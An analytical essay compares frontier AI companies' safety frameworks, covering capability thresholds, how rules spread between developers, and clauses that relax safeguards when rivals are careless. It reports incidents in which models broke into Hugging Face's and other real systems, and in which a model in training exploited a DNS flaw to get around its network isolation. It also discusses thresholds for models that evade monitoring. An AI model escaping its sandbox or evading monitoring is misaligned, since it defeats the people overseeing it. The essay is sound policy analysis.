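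Suppose that a novice with the tools of 2021 had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a working weapon. Since then, free tools, including other companies' AI models, have raised the chance to 8 in 100,000. A new model would raise it to 10 in 100,000. Compared with 2021, a novice who has this model is ten times as likely to succeed, which surely counts as meaningful help. Compared with what is already public, the novice is only 25% more likely to succeed, and Amazon could reasonably conclude that this isn't material. (Amazon's own example of an existing tool is internet search. If it doesn't count AI models as tools, the two baselines are closer than this.)

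If ten companies in turn each released a model 25% more helpful than anything already public, they could all stay below Amazon's threshold, yet together they would raise a novice's chance of success more than ninefold (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3). The Frontier Model Forum calls this a shifting goalpost and notes that a fixed baseline year prevents it. But with a fixed year, a model in 2030 could cross OpenAI's threshold while being no more helpful than a dozen free alternatives.

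The word "reliably" makes an even bigger difference. If it means succeeding at least half the time, a model would have to multiply the novice's original chance by 50,000. A model that gave each of the 200 attackers in the earlier example a 1 in 100 chance would not make any of them reliable, but at 10,000 deaths per success the expected toll would be

200 × 1/100 × 10,000 = 20,000 a year.

Amazon would presumably act long before that. It would then be applying a stricter standard than its threshold literally states, and outsiders cannot tell how much stricter.

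### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

The wordings vary more in these two areas.

| Developer | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not covered by its thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI or automated research | Could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | High: equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
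| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can automate any of its AI research teams at about the same cost |
| Meta | Breaks into a fully patched corporate network, finds and exploits unknown flaws before defenders fix them, or runs large-scale scams | No separate threshold |
| Microsoft | High: helps people with low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. Critical: helps people with low skill exploit major flaws, or experts attack hardened targets in new ways | High: does several days' general work alone, or most coding at expert level. Critical: automates the whole research process at a fraction of the labour cost |
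| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable flaws and automate their use | Replaces human researchers and fully automates the research, development and deployment of models that pose severe risk |
| xAI | No numerical threshold | No separate threshold |

Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's model would meet the company's Critical threshold, so OpenAI would have to halt development.

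The model would presumably reach Google DeepMind's only cyber level. The company would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model, but not before using it internally or developing it further. It recommends Security Level 2+ for the weights. It accepts that state hackers might want such a model, but expects automated defences to adapt after a theft and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

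Anthropic sets thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. An earlier version of these thresholds, which METR quotes, listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation. Anthropic explained that the right threshold was unclear, and that strict safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic might still restrict a model with strong cyber abilities, but none of its current thresholds would require it to.

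In August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that its model Astra was Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was tightening its security controls and pausing any work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Part of this was a response to a separate incident, in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

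These measures were expensive, but OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, which the phrase "halt further development" might suggest it had to do. The framework arguably allows this, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which a company can do long before it finishes building them. Even so, OpenAI's rules gave it a reason to interrupt development that Google DeepMind's cyber level would not have given.

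The other companies measure cyber ability differently. Amazon and Microsoft describe the skill of the person the model helps. Meta's thresholds for break-ins and scams refer to the price of similar services on the black market. Magic, a small company, has one of the easiest thresholds to test. It covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. It also covers a case in which a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

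For automated research, Anthropic and OpenAI both measure the speed of progress. Anthropic looks for a rate that is twice what it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. In its example, a year of progress triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold improvement. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold improvement.

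OpenAI looks for a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Its example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take only four weeks at that speed. On Anthropic's scale, five ordinary years in one would mean

9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 59,049 times.

If AI tripled the speed of progress, the improvement would be 729-fold. A company in that position would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but be far short of this part of OpenAI's.

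The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds narrows if extra staff and hardware have sped up progress since 2024. Anthropic excludes speed-ups that come from hiring more people or buying more hardware, while OpenAI compares the overall pace with 2024. If new staff and hardware had already doubled that pace, AI would have to speed it up only another two and a half times to reach OpenAI's fivefold mark. Google DeepMind gives no number and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

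The companies also differ on cost. A model that could do all of a company's AI research at three times the cost of its human staff would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times the cost. It probably wouldn't meet Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable costs, and it clearly wouldn't meet Microsoft's Critical threshold, which requires a fraction of the labour cost. Amazon sets no cost limit but requires the model to automate deployment as well as research.

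A low threshold can have mild consequences, so Anthropic's does not by itself make it the strictest developer. When its models cross that threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models systematically for misalignment, pursue experimental security projects and publish externally reviewed reports. OpenAI would have to halt development at its higher threshold. But if AI had merely tripled the speed of OpenAI's research, the company would probably be at High, where its framework requires only better security.

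Anthropic and Google DeepMind are similarly strict, at least in what they recommend, about how well the industry should protect a model that can automate AI research. Both point to level four on a security scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, and both say the wider field would have to adopt it.

### Companies that measure something else

xAI's biological threshold is a score on a test. The company worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build a set of harmless and restricted questions, and it will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. According to METR, xAI and Magic emphasise numerical benchmarks much more than most other developers.

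xAI's number has the advantage that two people running the test should agree on the result. But it measures how often a model refuses, and most other companies' thresholds concern what the model could do without safeguards. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes if it refuses nearly every question, while a weak model that tries to answer everything fails. Refusal is also less protective than the number suggests. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions, and each rewording of a question has an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tries 20 rewordings will get at least one answer 56% of the time. In practice a stubborn model might refuse them all, and a clever attacker might need only two.

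For loss of control, xAI uses a test called MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model passes if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases, which seems a very low standard. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its models' basic refusals, because outside assessors had found the models less capable than a human professional.

NVIDIA and Cohere depart further from the common plan, since neither sets capability thresholds. NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips, sorts models by capabilities, intended use and how autonomously they act. The risks it lists include large-scale unlawful discrimination, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

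These exceptions show that a company can publish a framework without adopting its rivals' thresholds. They are weaker evidence that the largest developers think independently. NVIDIA and Cohere have less reason to plan for a model that helps a bioterrorist, because their models are not among the most capable, and their customers care more about discrimination and insecure code.

### Shared phrases

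OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds are worded most alike for risks that neither company understands well. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the highest tier for loss of control describes a model with so much situational awareness and stealth that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". METR quotes a similar level from Google DeepMind's previous framework, for models with enough "situational awareness and stealth" that, even with monitoring, the company "cannot detect or rule out" a serious threat to human control.

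The two companies also use the same caveat about manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is "subject to further research and may be substantially changed over time", and Google DeepMind uses the same words with an added comma. The two teams are unlikely to have written this independently, although both could have taken it from a third document.

Copying a caveat has little effect on safety, but the loss-of-control passage matters more because it defines when a model becomes dangerous. Its copying also fits the theory of imitation under uncertainty, which predicts that companies copy most closely where they understand a risk least. Companies also understand automated research poorly, yet they have chosen quite different measures for it, which is a problem for the theory. Perhaps they have less need to borrow a definition there because they can observe the speed of their own research.

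In April 2026, six weeks before OpenAI's document came out, Google DeepMind revised its framework and dropped the higher of its two levels for misaligned AI, the one that OpenAI's tier resembles.

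## Who changed first and who followed, 2023 to 2026

Companies mostly learn about one another's rules by reading them, so the order in which they changed their frameworks limits who could have followed whom. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, but Google DeepMind was the first to set a separate threshold for AI research, and OpenAI was the first to track persuasion, though it later stopped.

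### The versions

Most of the dates below come from the documents themselves, Anthropic's changelog, and Google DeepMind's page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists the framework's versions.

| Date | Developer and version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI Beta | Four levels for each risk, with persuasion among the risks |
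| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Critical Capability Levels, two of them for AI research |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Capability and safeguards reports, and a threshold for AI research |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Safety cases for misuse, and levels for deceptive AI |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | More detailed thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Two levels instead of four, capability and safeguards reports, a separate category for AI research, no persuasion |
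| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrower security requirement |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation, and safety cases for large internal deployments |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Risk Reports, and company plans kept apart from advice to the industry |
| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Four smaller revisions |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Tracked Capability Levels, and stronger security against misuse |
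| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | A separate document for Californian and European law |

Anthropic has published nine versions in this period, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two, not counting the document for regulators.

### Features that spread

| Feature | First | Later adopters, with the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI (3 months), Google DeepMind (8 months) |
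| Separate threshold for AI research | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Anthropic (5 months), OpenAI (11 months) |
| Capability and safeguards reports | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI (6 months) |
| Safety cases, or similar arguments | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Anthropic (21 months), OpenAI (28 months, as guidelines) |
| Levels below the main thresholds | OpenAI, December 2023, dropped April 2025 | Google DeepMind (28 months) |
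| Published Risk Reports | Anthropic, February 2026 | Neither of the others |

OpenAI published graded levels three months after Anthropic, but it took less time than that to react. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, which opened six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI described its planned framework and said it was setting up a team to run it. It may have started work on the framework before Anthropic's policy came out.

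The three companies also graded different things. Anthropic assigned each model a single overall safety level, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a separate scale for each kind of risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) graded safeguards, with five levels of security for the model's weights and four levels of protection for released models.

All three have since moved away from these scales. Google DeepMind replaced its four levels of protection with a review process in February 2025, OpenAI cut its four risk levels to two that April, and Anthropic stopped defining new safety levels in February 2026. This reversed the order in which they had adopted the scales, so the other two weren't following Anthropic. Anthropic says it can't yet predict which safeguards future models will need. The other companies faced the same difficulty, which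 could explain the retreat without any imitation.

Google DeepMind introduced the separate threshold for AI research. The first version of its framework had a level for models that could greatly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms. A higher level covered models that could automate the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) changed the tripling to a doubling of overall AI progress, and the "fraction" to a "competitive cost". Anthropic's current threshold also combines a doubling with competitive costs. The resemblance is noticeable, but a doubling is the obvious round number to choose. Google DeepMind has since removed its own figure.

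Microsoft's threshold may be a better sign of copying. In December 2025, METR's collection of thresholds still listed Microsoft as requiring automation at a fraction of the labour cost, a condition Google DeepMind had dropped ten months earlier. If Microsoft took the condition from Google DeepMind, it did not follow when Google DeepMind dropped it.

OpenAI had previously treated AI research as part of a broader category, model autonomy, which also included a model's ability to survive and copy itself. In April 2025 it made AI research a separate category, arguing that rapid self-improvement was a distinct danger and required different tests. This is a good reason, but OpenAI could also have given it after first noticing the distinction in a rival's framework.

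Capability reports and safeguards reports spread faster. A capability report records the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a safeguards report records the evidence on whether the protections are good enough. Anthropic required both from October 2024, and OpenAI adopted both, under the same names, exactly six months later.

Google DeepMind relied instead on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It required one in 2024 at the second-highest of its four levels of protection, and from February 2025 for the general release of any model that had reached a misuse threshold. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, which is much the same idea. OpenAI followed in September 2026 with early guidelines titled *Towards safety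 cases for frontier AI training*. The paper attributes the method to other safety-critical industries and mentions aviation and nuclear power. All three companies could have taken the idea from those industries.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on levels below their main thresholds. OpenAI had a Medium level from the start and dropped it in April 2025. A year later Google DeepMind added its Tracked Capability Levels, which require an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a risk becomes severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, calls this good practice and recommends it to other companies. It also points out that for weapons the new level differs from the old one only in saying "significant" instead of "severe", and that Google DeepMind doesn't explain the boundary between the two. A company that copied the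 level would have to set that boundary itself.

OpenAI's document for regulators, which appeared six weeks after Google DeepMind's revision, also has a tier below the one that matches its High threshold. Six weeks is probably too short for OpenAI to have added the lower tier in response. A simpler explanation is that European guidance calls for risk tiers.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has adopted Anthropic's Risk Reports, which may go to outside reviewers. The GovAI commentary suggests that Google DeepMind could do something similar. Rivals may need more time, since nine months is shorter than several of the lags in the table. But Risk Reports also expose a company to more criticism than internal reports do, which would slow their spread under almost any theory.

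### What the companies say they borrowed

OpenAI is the most specific about how other developers influenced it. It lists "updated frameworks from industry peers" among the reasons for its 2025 revision, and in its announcement it thanks those peers for their insights. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's five criteria. In another, it writes that its reports parallel Anthropic's, which strictly means only that they are alike.

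OpenAI had begun its revision before it acknowledged Anthropic's or Meta's documents. In a progress report dated 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was already working on new thresholds and safeguards, drawing on a year of testing and expert feedback. So the other two companies' documents probably shaped a revision that OpenAI would have made anyway.

Google DeepMind's acknowledgement is broader. In 2024 it said its framework was informed by the wider conversation on "Responsible Capability Scaling", a term the British government had used in guidance for companies. By September 2025, the framework's first footnote linked to that guidance, Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements, METR's comparison of frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum's reports. In April 2026, Google DeepMind replaced the link to Anthropic's announcement with links to Anthropic's log of changes and legal compliance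 framework. Google DeepMind was evidently following Anthropic's revisions, but the footnote doesn't connect any particular threshold to a rival.

The companies admit to borrowing forms of documentation and a method for selecting risks, but none admits to copying a rival's threshold. A company that had done so would have little reason to mention it, so this silence is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

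The passage on loss of control that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's documents share suggests borrowing more strongly than any footnote does. Google DeepMind introduced it in February 2025, for models that could evade even a system monitoring their reasoning. It described its approach to deceptive AI as one possible approach and offered no safeguard at that level beyond further research. In September 2025 it described these levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". If OpenAI took the wording of its highest tier from Google DeepMind, its legal compliance includes an illustration that Google DeepMind never tied to a decision about release.

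### Hoping to be copied

Anthropic lists "example-setting" first among the ways it hopes to advance its recommendations for the industry, ahead of solving technical problems and lobbying. The two other leading developers published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, which gives it some reason to believe that rivals will follow its example.

Rivals choose which parts of a company's example to follow. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework introduced Risk Reports but withdrew the company's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. The Future of Life Institute rates the framework as comparatively detailed, but one of its main recommendations is that Anthropic reverse a change made in version 3.0. A rival that wanted to justify relaxing its own rules could cite the withdrawn commitment and ignore the Risk Reports.

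Google DeepMind argued in February 2025 that its recommended security levels would be of limited social use unless the whole field applied them, a year before Anthropic made a similar argument about safeguards in general. Google DeepMind also weakened its language on halting work. In 2024 it wrote that it "would" put release or development on hold, or take other steps, if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, but in 2025 it wrote that its response "may" include a hold. On this subject, Anthropic is at least as likely to have followed Google DeepMind as to have led it.

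The GovAI commentary raises a milder concern, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for regulators separate from the one that describes their own approach. The author considers this separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes the fact that Google DeepMind hasn't done the same.

### Opposite decisions on manipulation

In 2023, OpenAI counted persuasion among the dangers it tracked. It would rate a model Critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category, saying it didn't meet the five criteria for inclusion.

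In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. OpenAI thought society as a whole should deal with much of the problem. He agreed for lesser risks, but argued that society could not respond if a model could talk its members into almost anything. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 to assess the argument. The model's response called it logically coherent but strategically unconvincing, and recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject for research.

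Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) apply the level to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably cause severe harm. They say it builds on the company's own research into how AI models manipulate people.

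This is the clearest case of two leading developers making opposite decisions about the same danger. If Google DeepMind had given much weight to OpenAI's judgement, it could have justified leaving manipulation out, but each company gave its own reason. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because Google DeepMind's level requires severe harm and OpenAI had doubted that persuasion belonged among the severe risks at all.

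Borrowing may even have contributed to the split. OpenAI used criteria partly informed by Meta's framework to exclude persuasion from its list of dangers, which left that list less like another rival's.

Manipulation then returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026, in a document for regulators. The document covers "harmful manipulation", a phrase Google DeepMind had used eight months earlier. OpenAI wrote it to comply with the European code, which also uses the phrase, so the dates alone don't show that OpenAI followed Google DeepMind. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says defines its own approach to the most serious risks, still leaves persuasion out.

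### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Most of the text OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by late November. It was still using the old one when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and on 28 September it wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage from training to release, but OpenAI didn't present it as a new edition.

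OpenAI's own accidents have shaped what it has published so far more than its rivals have. As Constantin reported, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools.

A smaller incident followed on 20 September. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's account. A model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause such activity if they couldn't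 rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of barriers. It has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Each change addresses a failure that OpenAI observed in its own systems, so it had little need to look to its rivals for justification.

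Some elements do resemble other developers' earlier work. Google DeepMind used safety cases first, and in September 2025 it extended them to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI now reviews models before its staff use them outside isolated research systems. But OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards for large internal deployments of models with High cyber abilities, and in 2024 Google DeepMind had mentioned monitoring such deployments. Either company could be seen as the leader, depending on which of these statements is counted as the start.

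Other developers may soon adopt similar rules for isolating models during training, though not necessarily because they are following OpenAI. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident became public, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests.

### How much the order can show

Five of the features discussed here have clear starting dates at both companies, and Anthropic adopted all five before OpenAI: graded levels, a separate threshold for AI research, the two kinds of report, structured arguments for safety, and a separate document for regulators. By the earlier coin-flip calculation, such a run would happen by chance once in 16 times.

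That overstates the evidence, because the threshold for AI research and the reports arrived in the same two documents, Anthropic's version 2.0 and OpenAI's version 2. Counting them as one event leaves four events, and one company would lead on all four by chance one time in eight. The list also includes only features that spread, which anyone looking for imitation will notice more than features that didn't.

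How often each company publishes matters even more. Suppose the two companies never copied each other, and a new idea reached both on the same random day between OpenAI's first and second versions. Each company would include it in its next version. Those versions were 484 days apart, and Anthropic published in October 2024 and again 15 days before OpenAI's second version. OpenAI would therefore be first only if the idea arrived in those last 15 days. Anthropic would appear to lead in

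469 / 484 ≈ 97%

of cases, without having influenced anyone. Any idea that arrived in the first 302 days, which is 62% of the period, would also show a lag of exactly six months. That is the lag for the capability and safeguards reports. The evidence that OpenAI was looking at Anthropic comes from its footnote and the matching names, and the six months add nothing to it.

The dates help rule out simple accounts of who followed whom. Anthropic can't have been the source of every shared feature, because Google DeepMind published a threshold for AI research five months before Anthropic did. Google DeepMind also included manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion.

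Better evidence of herding would be a rule change that a company made soon after a rival's, outside its normal schedule, with no new law, model or accident to explain it. None of the 16 versions and documents in the table clearly contains such a change.

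## Rules that tie one company's safeguards to its competitors'

A company can follow a rival without rewriting its framework if the framework already sets out when the company may do so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published competitor-contingent clauses, which make a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. Most of these clauses let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weak. Anthropic's current policy also has some that call for stronger safeguards when a rival's are strong.

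### What the clauses allow

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to its own, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

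Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause is narrower, because it lets the company reduce its safeguards, but never below the rival's.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies guard them. The three conditions don't apply to this review, so the committee could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment.

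Google DeepMind's standard tests allow comparisons with other developers. Before it releases a model that someone could misuse, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. It reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. For the security of a model's weights, it can either reach the level it recommends or judge its existing security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of similar models. Neither test includes OpenAI's requirements to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

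Anthropic had an escape clause before OpenAI did. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version's condition was much easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It could do so because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many people believed Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause.

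The third version, from 2026, has an appendix of commitments for three situations. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
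| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better, and that Anthropic could match it at comparable effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

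The last promise pushes safeguards upwards, including expensive ones, because it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's rather than with Anthropic's current spending. But the promise doesn't apply if, for example, a competitor can monitor its models cheaply because it owns its data centres, and Anthropic would have to pay twice as much.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the evidence to know which situation it is in. Suppose three competitors are all careful, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to prove it. The chance that all three can is 0.7³, or about 34%, so about two times in three Anthropic would have no obligation to match them, even though all three were careful. Under OpenAI's clause, uncertainty keeps the obligation in place, because OpenAI must maintain its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival's are weak.

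In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation it worries about most. It says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and in April 2026 it reworded the policy to make clear that it remains free to do so. If Anthropic goes ahead in a dangerous industry partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide, but when that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

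The way a company defines a threshold can also tie its rules to its competitors. Under the previous version of Meta's framework, a model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. No model can do that if a rival's model already enables the same attack, so a rival's release without safeguards could have kept Meta's model below the threshold even without an escape clause. Meta replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, where the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute", which depends much less on what else is available. Meta still compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies', to anticipate its risks and choose tests and safeguards.

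The biological weapons thresholds that METR quotes from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI contain no rule about rivals' safeguards. Amazon's threshold still depends on its competitors, because its baseline changes with them.

Because OpenAI's baseline is fixed, a careless rival can weaken OpenAI's safeguards but can't stop OpenAI's model from counting as dangerous, so the danger at least stays visible.

### Three developers and one weak link

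Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are the only developers of a dangerous kind of model. While all three have safeguards on their models, the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. If any one of them drops its safeguards, the risk rises to 1% a year, because attackers choose the unguarded model.

Alder drops its safeguards first, to save money, and adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk. Birch then calculates that the marginal risk of doing the same is zero, because attackers can already use Alder's model, and drops its safeguards too. Cedar follows for the same reason. Each company can now truthfully report that its own marginal risk is zero, since the risk would still be 1% if it alone restored its safeguards. But together they have raised the risk of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

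Birch's calculation was correct for that year, but it didn't account for the risk becoming harder to reverse. Alder could have brought the risk back down to 0.1% by itself while it was the only unguarded company, but no single company could do so after Birch followed.

Suppose a public outcry forces Alder to restore its safeguards after two years. If Birch and Cedar have stayed guarded, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is

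1 − 0.99² × 0.999⁸ ≈ 2.8%.

If they dropped their safeguards along with Alder and don't restore them, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Following Alder therefore adds almost 7 percentage points over the decade, but nothing in the first two years. OpenAI's first condition could cover this increase, because it concerns the overall risk and has no time limit. Google DeepMind asks how much risk a particular release adds, which leads more naturally to Birch's narrow calculation.

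### When attackers can't switch freely

The conclusion that Birch and Cedar add nothing depends on every attacker being able to switch to Alder. Suppose instead that attackers start out evenly divided among the three companies' models, and that only half would switch to find an unguarded one. When Alder drops its safeguards, its model helps its own third of the attackers and half of the other two thirds. That is two thirds of all attackers, so the risk rises by 0.6 points instead of 0.9. When Birch follows, its model helps the attackers who had stayed with it, which adds another 0.15 points.

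| Share of attackers who would switch | Added by the first company | Added by the second | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Even if 90% would switch, Birch's decision adds 0.03 points. That is about 3% of the risk that already exists after Alder's decision, but 30% of the risk when all three companies were careful. Whether Birch has "meaningfully" increased the risk depends on which baseline it uses, and OpenAI's clause doesn't specify one.

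Attackers might not switch to a rival's unguarded model, because they may not know whose safeguards are weakest, the model may not be available where they live, or it may be less capable. OpenAI's High level covers a wide range of models, from those that barely give a novice meaningful help to those just short of Critical. If a rival releases an unguarded model at the bottom of that range and OpenAI's is near the top, attackers would still gain a lot from getting past OpenAI's safeguards.

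The marginal risk argument is weakest for misaligned models. If Alder's model might sabotage Alder's research, an equally untrustworthy model at Birch adds to the danger, much as in the bottom row of the table. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this. It lists other companies' safeguards among the factors it considers when assessing misuse, but leaves them out of the corresponding list for automated research and misalignment. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, covers all the dangers the company tracks most closely, including AI that improves itself.

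### Staying ahead of the weakest rival

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer in order to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This would work fairly well if every developer made the same promise. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have safeguards that stop 90% of attackers. None of them is allowed to loosen its safeguards first, because none has a weaker rival. If Alder breaks its promise and drops to 50%, Birch and Cedar are allowed to drop to just above 50%. Alder isn't allowed to drop further, because it is now the weakest, so the decline ends at about 50%.

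The decline can continue if Alder never made the promise. Alder loosened its safeguards to attract customers who wanted a less restricted product, and it loses most of that advantage when Birch and Cedar drop to 55%. So Alder drops to 30% and they follow to 35%, then Alder drops to 10% and they follow to 15%. Birch and Cedar keep their promise at every step, but their extra five points protect hardly anyone because most attackers use Alder's model.

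OpenAI's other requirements could slow the loosening of safeguards across companies. Each public acknowledgement gives customers, staff and regulators a chance to object. Requiring rigorous confirmation also makes it less likely that a company will wrongly conclude a rival has dropped its safeguards. If there were a 5% chance of that mistake each year, there would be a 40% chance of at least one in ten years, and one could be enough to start every company loosening its safeguards.

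A fixed minimum would be more reliable than a promise to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic has such a minimum for the biological threat from amateurs, where it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections whatever its competitors do. It has moved away from fixed minimums for more capable models.

### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments

Under the second version of its policy, if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to use temporary measures that were just as effective. If it had none, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was the security of the weights, delete them. It also had to pause the training of any equally or more capable model until its security met the standard. The escape clause was the main exception. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

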